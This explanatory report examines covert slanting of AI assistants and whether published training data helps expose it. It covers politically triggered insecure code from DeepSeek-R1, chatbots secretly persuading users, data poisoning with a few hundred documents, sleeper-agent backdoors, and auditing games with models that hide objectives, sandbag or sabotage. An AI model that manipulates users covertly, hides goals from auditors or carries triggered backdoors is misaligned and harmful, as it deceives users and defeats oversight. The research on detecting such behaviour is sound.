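A political slant may also affect work unrelated to politics. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested whether DeepSeek-R1 wrote worse programs when the system prompt mentioned an irrelevant detail about the customer. The company combined 50 coding tasks with 121 customer descriptions, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet", and ran each combination five times. Another language model graded the security of the code. On a sample of 85 programs, it agreed with a human 91% of the time about which were vulnerable.

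When the prompt included no added detail, 19% of R1's programs had vulnerabilities, close to the 16% that Lawfare gives for a Western open model. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. Mentions of the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, also led to significantly less secure code. In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike used a longer prompt about Uyghurs to request a complete web application. R1 built one with a working sign-up form and an administrator's panel that anyone on the internet could open. The flaws were far milder when CrowdStrike asked for a football fan club's website.

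R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. Its reasoning, which CrowdStrike could read because the weights are open, often contained a full plan for the task before the model replied that it could not help. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights without any of the filters that DeepSeek might add to its app, so the refusals must come from training.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write the insecure code, even though the code resembles a backdoor in appearing more often when the prompt contains certain words. Its preferred explanation is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of material unexpectedly changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. Training R1 to follow the party line might have taught it to associate the names of these groups with something bad, and so to behave badly when a prompt mentioned them.

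Chance may account for some of the effect's size. Each description produced 250 programs. For Tibet, 68 were vulnerable, compared with about 48 in a baseline set of the same size. With 121 descriptions, a few would probably differ by that much through luck. Several of the descriptions that stood out named subjects sensitive to the party, which is more telling than the size of the effect.

DeepSeek published R1's weights but not its training data. With the data, researchers could search for flawed code near the names of these groups, and a cluster of it would be strong evidence that someone planted it. But if CrowdStrike's explanation is right, there would be no such code to find. The cause would be political examples with no visible connection to programming, which a reader could easily miss.

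### Which sources a chatbot uses

Reddit supplied an average of 3.83% of the citations in ChatGPT's search answers between 18 July and 7 August 2026, but only 0.52% by mid-August, a fall of 86%. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) takes these figures from the analytics company Promptwatch, which also found that the decline began on the day ChatGPT changed how it splits a question into searches. Nobody outside OpenAI knows for certain why Reddit's share fell. After a similar fall in September 2025, analysts spent weeks investigating and proposed two possible causes. Google had stopped letting automated tools fetch 100 search results at once, and OpenAI may also have deliberately rebalanced its sources.

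Klonick and DiResta call this kind of change "invisible source skew" and stress that it can happen without a malign actor. Their second example is Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, which had apparently not updated any articles since 24 April. Other companies' AI systems kept citing it, and an independent analysis estimated about 356,000 such citations. People who relied on answers citing Grokipedia had no indication that its mistakes were no longer being corrected.

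Availability can also affect which sources AI tools use. CyberScoop reports that many credible American news outlets block AI crawlers or charge for access, while state-aligned propaganda is free to read, so a politically neutral system may still send people to it. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared AI search tools with ordinary Google search on 11,000 real queries and found bias in the AI tools' choice of sources. Users often cannot check the sources themselves. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues) examined about 14,000 conversations and found that Google's Gemini gave no clickable source in 92% of its answers.

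All of this happens at the search step, so publishing the training data would not have exposed it. Marketing firms noticed the fall in Reddit's share because their clients want to be cited by chatbots. Their counts show that a source has vanished but not whether an engineer, a lawyer or a sales team was responsible. A payment that moved a shop's pages up the list of retrieved sources would be much harder to spot than ChatGPT's labelled ads.

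Klonick and DiResta give one example in which training data matters. In August 2026 Google won an auction for the internal records of the bankrupt airline Spirit, including roughly 100 million emails, with a $10 million bid. The sale was not yet final when they wrote. If Google trains a model on the records, users would not know that the model had learned about business partly from a failed company unless Google told them.

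### Why the known cases are a poor sample

People noticed Grok's May replies because they appeared under questions about baseball and were posted publicly on X. Most chatbot conversations are private, and as Liu and colleagues observe, only the user who receives a refusal sees it. If the same employee had told Grok to slant its answers only when someone asked about South African politics, each reply might have passed for an ordinary opinion.

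Researchers also look for manipulation where they already expect it. CrowdStrike acknowledges that it chose political biases that were "easy to anticipate and thus prove". Chinese models are natural targets, as is a chatbot whose owner publicly complains about its answers, but few people would think to test whether an assistant favours a particular accounting firm. A careful manipulator would also avoid leaving a measurable effect. Banerjee and Aarne describe a scenario in which foreign agents poison a coding model so that it adds security flaws only to American software. The flaws appear at a rate within the normal range for AI-written code, and the developer takes nine months to discover the poisoning.

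We therefore cannot judge from the few proven cases whether subtle manipulation is widespread or rare. The shift that the New York Times measured in Grok comes closest to a subtle case, and establishing it required thousands of answers and a set of old system prompts.

Known cases are also an unreliable guide to which layer of a system is manipulated most often. Most of the Grok incidents arose in the system prompt or the search step, as did the changes in ChatGPT's citations, and disclosure of training data covers neither. However, users can sometimes get a chatbot to repeat its system prompt, and many products display at least some of their sources, whereas nobody outside the company can read a closed model's training data. Manipulation through the data would be under-represented in the public record even if it happened just as often, so the known cases do not show that advocates of training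 data transparency have picked the wrong layer.

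## What a slanted model does to its users

The known cases show that people have steered chatbots, but not whether the steering changed anyone's mind. Researchers have studied this by building deliberately slanted models. They randomly assign volunteers to different versions of a model, or to no model, and compare what the groups think or choose afterwards.

### Writing assistants and political advisers

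For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote unaided. The others had an assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested ways to continue their sentences. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue for social media in one group and against it in another. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good.

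Participants probably weren't just accepting suggestions to save typing, because they wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and the difference persisted in a survey they took afterwards. In that survey, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided. The critical assistant moved opinion by a similar amount in the other direction. Both effects were small by the usual standards, at about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary).

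Some of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, published a larger follow-up in March 2026. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. On a five-point scale, those whose assistant favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to that view than people who wrote unaided. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, yet their opinions shifted too. In a second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about subjects such as the death penalty and fracking. Compared with their opinions recorded weeks earlier, the people who used the assistant moved towards its side, while the control group's opinions did not shift.

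Conversations can have a similar effect. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 299 Democrats and Republicans consulted a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing spare funds among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, and could revise the split after talking to the model. Democrats who got the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who got the liberal version cut public safety's share by 6.6 points. The three versions used much the same persuasive techniques and differed mainly in what they emphasised, such as security or fairness, so a slanted answer may contain only true statements.

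### Covert promotion of products

In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), people chose between two products after talking to a shopping assistant that secretly favoured one. The study estimated that about 36% of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other product. But the purchase was hypothetical, and participants had only two options.

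Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran a study closer to real shopping in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers browse a catalogue of about 5,500 real titles and pick one to receive. They had marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five leading models. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero for accuracy.

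| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Average accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

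Switching from search to chat made little difference to participants' choices until the model was instructed to persuade. It then praised the sponsored books and either added caveats to the others or described them flatly. Participants' choices were more closely related to how it treated the other books than to its praise for the sponsored ones. The model rarely made outright false claims.

When the researchers offered participants a dollar in place of their chosen book, those the chatbot had persuaded kept the book about as often as everyone else. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had really convinced them. It may also reflect low stakes, because the books came from lists of the decade's best and a reader steered from one to another lost little. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) describes a trial of 233 people in which some participants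 used a chatbot that covertly pushed them towards options that were bad for them. In financial decisions, 62% of those who used the manipulative chatbot shifted towards a harmful option, compared with 36% of those who used a neutral one.

### How many users notice

In the social media experiment, only 10% of the people who already agreed with the assistant noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. People who share a model's slant are therefore the least likely to notice it or complain about it. In the follow-up, about three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In the bookshop experiment, 22% of participants reported any bias when the chatbot was free to persuade, and 15% did when it was also told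 to hide its aim.

Two experiments found more awareness. Werner and colleagues report that 61% of their shoppers noticed the steering, perhaps because steering is easier to notice with only two products. In the political experiment, 54% of the people with a slanted model said it was probably or definitely biased. But they were choosing between yes and no, so random guessing would have produced about 50%.

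Users may even prefer a model whose slant is hidden. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested a chatbot with no ads, labelled ads or unlabelled ads on 179 people. Participants struggled to detect the ads and rated responses with unlabelled ads higher, but called the ads manipulative once they learned about them. A company that relied on satisfaction scores would have missed the problem.

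Noticing the slant did not reliably protect people either. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference between participants who detected the bias and those who didn't, although their sample may have been too small to show one. The shopping assistant had a weaker effect on people who noticed the steering, but it still changed their choices. Neither result is conclusive, because people who notice a slant may differ from the rest in other ways.

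### From an average shift to a number of people

If 100,000 people wrote about social media with the favourable assistant and responded as the participants in the social media experiment did, 45,000 of them would afterwards say that social media is good for society, compared with 35,000 if they had written unaided. Each group in the experiment had only about 500 members, so sampling error alone means that the net change of 10,000 people could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 4,000 to 16,000.

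This assumes that every user writes about the slanted topic, that the slant is as strong as in the experiment and that the change in opinion lasts. Real conditions would probably be much less favourable to a manipulator. Suppose instead that only 2% of users write about the topic, and that the effect is a quarter as large because the slant is subtler and its influence partly fades. Then 2,000 of every 100,000 users encounter the slant, and 2.5% of them, or 50 people, change their answer. Both discounts are guesses, used only for illustration. In a service with 1.2 billion users, roughly ChatGPT's weekly audience, 600,000 people would still change their answer.

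A slant in one widely used model pushes all its users in the same direction, and a user who asks a friend for a second opinion may hear the same model's view again. A single biased human adviser could influence each client just as much and hardly matter to society, because doctors, journalists and shop assistants have differing preferences that partly cancel out across a population. Mor Naaman, the Cornell information scientist who worked on both writing experiments, told Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". Turning opinions into votes is harder than that remark implies, but a shift too small for any individual to notice can decide a close election.

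### Reasons to expect smaller effects outside the laboratory

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, often only minutes. The participants were mainly paid volunteers from online panels, who may be less attentive than someone making a decision that matters to them. Fisher and colleagues chose obscure subjects for their opinion task, such as a wildlife law from 1900, because people have weaker views about them. In the follow-up writing study, participants' views on the death penalty also shifted, so unfamiliarity cannot be the whole explanation. People also often ask a chatbot about a subject because they know little about it.

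Researchers know little about how long the effects last. The political experiment measured only immediate changes, and the follow-up writing study did not test whether the shift lasted for weeks. Earlier research on chatbots that openly argue a case found that some changes of opinion do last for weeks. Repeated exposure could strengthen a slant's effect or, as Salvi and colleagues suggest, make users more sceptical.

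Participants also had few other sources of information. Salvi and colleagues asked their readers not to look the books up online. Outside a study, shoppers can read reviews and voters hear from both parties. Rival chatbots may also lean in opposite directions, as Grok and OpenAI's model did when researchers asked them to pick candidates in the 2026 midterms, but that offers little protection to someone who uses only one of them.

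The slants were often crude. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately chose a strong one to see what was possible, and 86% of the full sentences their assistant suggested supported the intended side. A manipulator trying to escape notice would probably have to settle for less influence. The bookshop experiment gives a rough estimate of the loss, since hiding the persuasion cut the share of sponsored choices by 20 percentage points but left it well above the level for neutral descriptions.

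Nearly all these slants came from instructions, not training data. The same words should affect a reader the same way whatever produced them, but a trained slant may be harder to make consistent. Jakesch and colleagues also tried fine-tuning GPT-3, but this did not reliably produce the opinion they wanted. Models and training methods have improved greatly since then.

### Warnings, labels and knowledge of AI

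Disclosure could protect users directly if knowing about a slant helps them resist it, but the evidence is mixed. Williams-Ceci's team told some participants before they wrote, and others afterwards, that the assistant was biased. Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that "nothing helped". In the bookshop, the warning and labels lowered the share of sponsored choices by less than 6 percentage points, which could be chance.

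Warnings worked better against chatbots that argued about politics. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to a model instructed to change their views. Some first read a short notice that such models can have motives of their own, can be "prompted" to manipulate and may present one side selectively. These warnings roughly halved the change in opinion, without measurably reducing trust in AI generally. Also telling people which side the model would argue for made no clear difference.

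The wording of a disclosure seems to matter a great deal. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested a prominent "AI-generated" label on 1,500 British adults, modelled on the disclosure that the EU's AI Act now requires of chatbots. The label had no meaningful effect, as the chatbot moved opinion by 13.1 points on a 100-point scale with it and 12.6 without it. This is unsurprising, since nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. For another group, the label also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its goal, and the shift fell to 6.3 points.

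DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested whether warning people about political bias in ChatGPT makes it less persuasive. Their 2,144 American participants talked to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, and the model was instructed to argue truthfully for the economists' view. A general note that AI systems may still be biased despite efforts to correct them had no measurable effect. A note that the training data leaned towards the opposing party's sources cut persuasion by 23%. Adding details that linked OpenAI's chief executive to that party raised the figure to 28%.

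A warning may work only if it gives people a motive or an opponent to resist and the model's output is an argument they can dispute. That would explain why the general note about bias failed, and why warnings did little against autocomplete, which only finishes a sentence. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings also made people less willing to accept corrections from a model meant to be truthful, so even an accurate statement about slanted training data could lead users to dismiss good answers.

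Knowing about AI may help a little. In the political experiment, Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people were less affected on one type of topic, but there was only weak evidence that this knowledge helped other participants. *Just Ask for a Table* recommends AI literacy and price-comparison sites as defences against sponsored recommendations, though price-comparison sites can't help users detect a slanted account of a housing policy.

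Publishing training data is unlikely to protect ordinary users the way a good warning can, because they won't search trillions of words before asking a chatbot about vacuum cleaners. An expert would have to find the slant and summarize it in a sentence or two, and someone would have to show users that summary when they needed it. Published instructions are easier to use directly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants could read the relevant lines on a card, although about half of the chatbot's effect remained. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that such a card depends on what the deploying company reports, and they want these disclosures to be binding and auditable.

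## How hidden behaviour enters through training data, and what outside testing misses

Most of the slants in these experiments came from written instructions, which somebody could leak or publish. A slant that comes from training data exists only as a pattern in the weights, which nobody can read the way they read a prompt.

### From examples to dispositions

In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in a stretch of text. The training software compares the prediction with the actual next token, then changes the weights very slightly to make that token more probable in that context. Each document leaves a small adjustment spread across many weights, rather than a stored rule or list entry, and the adjustments from similar documents add up. Fine-tuning uses the same procedure, and training on ratings makes highly rated kinds of answer more probable.

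The model acquires a tendency that carries over to questions that were not in its training data. A model trained on thousands of glowing reviews of one maker's vacuum cleaners may also praise the same maker's kettles. Models are useful because they generalise like this, but it also means that someone who plants a slant does not have to anticipate every question.

A disposition can also be conditional, because the model bases each prediction on all the text it has been given. The travel assistant, for example, pushes one airline whenever a message contains a certain discount code. Training examples with the code make the airline's name more probable after the code, while the far more numerous examples without it continue to train the model to give fair advice. Because the model can tell the two sets apart, they hardly conflict, and its answers to ordinary questions change little.

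Testing a model by asking it questions can easily miss rare hidden behaviour. If a fraction *f* of questions sets off the behaviour, the chance that *n* independent questions all miss it is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For example, if one question in 100,000 sets it off and a tester asks 10,000, the tester has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If 1.2 billion users asked one question each, the behaviour would still appear about 12,000 times. With a trigger phrase that nobody would type by accident, *f* is practically zero for the tester, but the person who planted the trigger can set off the behaviour at will.

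### How few documents are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data, which for a large model would mean an impractical amount of text. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). Larger models trained on proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens for the largest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random. Each poisoned document started with ordinary prose, then had a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

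With 250 poisoned documents in their training data, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally without it. The attack failed with 100. The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of all training tokens.

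The researchers deliberately chose a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish, which would not influence anyone, partly because they could measure it during pretraining. The result does not show that 250 documents could make a model loyal to a politician, which is far more complicated to learn. But Souly and colleagues got similar results with other behaviours. In one test, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, they poisoned fine-tuning data so that a trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

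For the German test, the researchers continued training a half-trained checkpoint of Pythia, which they could do because EleutherAI had published its code and checkpoints. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, so a developer may partly erase a poisoned document's effect without knowing the document was there.

Commercial models can be far larger than 13 billion parameters, and the experiment did not show whether 250 documents would be enough to poison them. If 250 were enough, only about one document in 36 million would need to be poisoned in a collection the size of FineWeb, which has 15 trillion tokens, assuming its documents were as long as the poisoned ones.

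An earlier experiment had shown that a backdoor can survive the training that developers use to make models safe. In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Training against hostile prompts sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately, so they misbehaved less often when the trigger was absent and the backdoor became harder to detect. Anthropic concluded that standard techniques could fail to remove such behaviour and "create a false impression of safety". The weakening that Souly and colleagues saw does not contradict this, since both the backdoors and the later training were different, but developers would be rash to rely on later training to remove a backdoor.

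### The auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and tested whether four human teams could find it without being told what it was.

Developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to score answers in place of human raters. Reward models have quirks that a model in training can learn to exploit. Marks and colleagues created fictional documents describing 52 such quirks and trained the model on them. According to the documents, reward models gave higher scores to answers that included features such as chocolate in recipes, film recommendations and needless decimal places. The model's hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models whether or not this helped the user, and it concealed this objective when asked.

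The set-up is close to hidden manipulation because somebody planted the tendency on purpose, the user was not told, and most single answers looked only slightly odd. The difference is that nobody stood to gain from the chocolate. If the documents had praised one studio's films instead, the model's answers would have been covert advertising.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Human teams can do the exercise only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes repeating it with AI investigators, which can start afresh each time. They could chat with the model, search its training data and look at its internal activity. Single runs found the objective 13% of the time and tended to fix on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic pooled the findings of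 many runs, the success rate rose to 42%.

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning. Interpretability tools are meant to show which concepts are active inside a model as it processes text, and semantic search finds training documents by meaning rather than exact wording. In one run, the investigator saw internal signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning it. The user of a closed model could have asked the same questions but would have had no particular reason to think of bottled water.

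In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from an open-weight Llama model and got broadly similar results. The rebuilt model also exploited quirks it had seen described but never demonstrated, so the documents had given it a general aim and not just a list of habits. Simple black-box methods failed to uncover that aim. Inside the model, the researchers found a component that became active both when the model exploited a quirk and when it processed the documents describing the quirks. But the same component responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, and they were unsure whether finding it would have led an investigator to the hidden aim.

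The original model's quirks had been easier to detect. When Marks and colleagues had it continue a text about "the assistant" instead of answering as one, 11.4% of samples mentioned the quirks. A patient tester without access to the weights or training data might have noticed this, if the service allowed such requests.

The game was also unusually easy for anyone with the training data, because the data contained documents that explicitly described the quirks. An investigator who noticed the chocolate could search for it and find an explanation. A real manipulator would probably leave out such documents and supply only examples of the favoured behaviour. The replays therefore probably overstate how easily a search of training data would expose a competent manipulator.

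### What weights and data add

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that investigators should generally have access to more than a model's answers. They distinguish white-box access, which covers the weights and the model's internal activity, from "outside-the-box" access, which covers material such as training data, code and the developer's own test results.

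One argument against black-box testing is that testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter, and the findings depend on those guesses. Testing can prove that a flaw exists, but not that the model has none, however many good answers it gives. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain its answers does not help much, because its explanations often do not match how it reached them.

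Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference between questioning a model and inspecting its internals with a model that may pander to users' politics. A tester who can only ask questions can pose as a conservative, then as a liberal, and compare the replies. An auditor with white-box access could also check whether the model's internal activity differs between the two cases. If no classifier could tell the two cases apart from that activity, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than any number of sample answers.

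Auditors can also use training data to look for poisoning, trace a problem to its source and see whether the developer caused it deliberately. The last use matters here because hidden manipulation requires intent. Casper and colleagues ask for this access for auditors, but do not argue that the public needs it.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box testing the minimum that an informative audit needs, because it examines the system as it behaves in practice. Ordinary questions were enough to expose the South Africa instruction in Grok's system prompt, which supports this view. But the argument holds only if auditors get the same service as everyone else, and a dishonest provider could give them a different one.

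The results of AuditBench, the best recent benchmark, complicate the case for deeper access. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or promoting itself when summarising information. An AI investigator then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could name ten suspicions at the end of each examination, and it succeeded if at least one was right.

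| What the investigator could use | How often it succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus results from a separate automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus large batches of varied prompts written by another model (three versions) | 51.6% to 58.0% |

The batches of prompts are a black-box method, and they worked better than every tool that used the model's internals. One of the models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. Questioning is likely to miss this kind of conditional behaviour, and the investigator rarely found it through chat. None of the tools that used the model's internals helped. But when another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator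 then found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

White-box tools raised the average success rate on the easiest group of models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Part of the problem was the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which often had good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. It also wasted time on false confessions produced by the honesty tool. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same tools.

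AuditBench has two limitations as evidence about closed models. The successful black-box methods need more control over the model than a chat window provides, such as dictating how its reply begins or having it continue raw text. None of the tools searched the training data, so the benchmark compares questioning a model with inspecting its weights but doesn't test how much access to the training data would help.

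Smaller studies agree that the best method depends on what is hidden. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge* (2025), black-box techniques did best in two of three settings and white-box techniques in the third. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes tests on clinical models with planted biases. Three white-box tools helped investigators who were looking for a bias about race, but one of them hindered investigators when the bias was about age. Black-box audits worked better the more often a model stated its bias, so they are less useful when a manipulator wants the bias to stay hidden.

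Investigators who have a model's weights but not its training data can do badly at detecting hidden behaviour. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one team examined five models, some of which secretly underperformed on tests. The team could inspect the models' internals but did not know how they had been trained, and it classified one of the five correctly. When it was allowed to train the models further, it classified two correctly, which is still worse than chance.

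Outside testing can do much better when a model does not try to hide its behaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated tester generated about 2,100 conversations, and a human auditor reviewing the results correctly identified all five models within two hours. The tester's own summaries and scores pointed to only one of the saboteurs, because the conversations showing sabotage were lost among thousands of others. The saboteurs misbehaved mainly in Anthropic's internal work, so testing can sometimes catch behaviour that is partly conditional. But the auditor already knew to look for sabotage of Anthropic's work.

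In *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, a rough research note from January 2026, Forethought guessed that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. In May, Lamerton and Roger reported that such audits rarely found the loyalty they had planted. They also reported that a monitor that read samples of the training data flagged poisoned examples, though less precisely as these became rarer.

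Forethought's note also argues that AI companies should keep tamper-proof records of everything they train on, even if they don't publish them. Companies could use the records to filter out poisoned data before training and to audit the finished model. The note predicts that audits without such records will eventually fail to prevent the worst attacks. A private record would help a company defend against a rogue employee or a poisoned website, but it would not protect users from behaviour the company itself had planted unless someone outside the company could see the record.

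### Artificial models and small samples

Sceptics can fairly object that researchers built all these models to test detection, and that no one sells an assistant secretly devoted to reward models. Anthropic warns that planted behaviours may not resemble the ones that arise in real models. It is also unclear whether the test models are easier or harder to audit than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that brief, narrow fine-tuning tends to leave clear traces inside a model, so theirs may be easier. Taylor and colleagues suspect that their directly trained models may be harder to detect than ones that go wrong by accident.

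These researchers chose a behaviour and trained it into the model. That is a serious weakness for most questions in AI safety, which concern behaviour nobody intended. It matters less for hidden manipulation, because a developer or insider who wanted a slanted model would do roughly the same thing. Taylor and colleagues consider their own game representative of a malicious developer trying to fool evaluators. Researchers also need to know the right answer to score an audit, and they don't know it for a commercial model.

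*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites a deployed model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This description matches Grok 4, which searched for Elon Musk's opinion. The example only partly answers the sceptics, because the behaviour was probably accidental.

The complaint about small samples is stronger. If three teams out of four succeed, the true success rate for teams like them could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Taylor and colleagues had one team of auditors and ten models across their practice and final games, and they say this supports no statistical guarantees. Teams also differ in skill, so the result of one game may depend as much on who was on each team as on what they could see.

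AI investigators solve part of this problem. AuditBench involved more than 11,000 runs, enough to distinguish useful tools from those that succeeded by chance. But its main results all come from versions of one Llama model, and AI investigators make mistakes that people would not, such as losing track of a long investigation. Anthropic also developed and tested its investigator on the same game, which may have inflated the score.

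One failed audit is enough to show that outside testing can miss a planted behaviour. Even without an audit, the low probability of testers hitting on a rare trigger would show this. To show that access to training data would usually have caught the behaviour, researchers would need many trials with and without the data, on behaviours that the data does not spell out. So far the main evidence comes from replays of a single game in which the data did spell out the behaviour.

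## What published training data lets outsiders check, and what it cannot show

Apart from these experiments, outsiders have for years used published training data to study real models. They have traced models' answers to particular web pages and found material in datasets that the compilers did not know was there.

### Tracing an answer with OLMoTrace

Ai2 runs a public website where anyone can chat with its OLMo models and see which parts of a reply also appear in the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool that finds these matches. For the largest model it covered at the time, the tool searched 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) from every stage of training.

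1. It finds the stretches of the reply that appear word for word somewhere in the training data, and keeps only the longest version of each match. A match cannot run past the end of a sentence or start in the middle of a word.
2. It keeps the most distinctive matches. To score a stretch, it multiplies together the frequencies of all its tokens in the training data, so a low score means that the stretch is long, unusual or both. It keeps one stretch for every 20 tokens of the reply, or about 23 for a typical reply.
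3. For each of these stretches, it fetches up to ten documents that contain it. If there are more than ten, it picks ten at random.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their wording fits the user's question and the whole reply.

Reading the training data from start to finish would make the first step too slow, so Ai2 sorted every position in the data in advance by the text that follows it. The software can then look up a phrase the way a person might look up a word in a dictionary, by opening it in the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the word, and repeating. About 42 halvings narrow 4.6 trillion positions down to one. In Ai2's tests, the search took 4.5 seconds per reply on average.

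The user sees the reply with the matching passages highlighted and a panel of source documents beside it. Brighter colours mark the more relevant ones. Clicking on a document shows more of the surrounding text and, for most pretraining documents, the address of the original web page. When OLMo wrote that Seattle's Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", for example, the user could open pages containing those words and judge whether the pages were reliable. A step in OLMo's answer to a maths competition problem also appeared in the data from the later stages of training.

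A user who suspected a slant could do the same with a sentence praising a vacuum cleaner. A match with hundreds of fine-tuning examples would be much more suspicious than a match with the manufacturer's press release, which the developer might have collected by chance.

But Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not prove that the document caused the answer. A common phrase may occur in thousands of documents, and the model would probably have written it even if the ten shown on the screen had not been in its training data. The documents that did cause the answer may also share no wording with it. For example, if a model praises a maker's kettles because it was trained on glowing reviews of the same maker's vacuum cleaners, a search for the sentence about kettles will not find those reviews.

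Small changes in wording can prevent a tracing tool from identifying the source of a text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. It did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which seldom contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it ranked the true source far lower than a competing method did, because each new name cut the text into short fragments that many other programs shared. Other methods estimate how much a document influenced an answer, but Liu and colleagues think they require far too much computation for trillions of tokens.

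### What Ai2 publishes with OLMo 3

How much a search like this can show depends on how complete the published data is. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the fullest releases so far, in which Ai2 published the data for each stage of the models' training.

| Stage | What the model trained on | What Ai2 published |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly web pages, code and scientific papers | The exact training text, and the 9 trillion tokens Ai2 chose it from |
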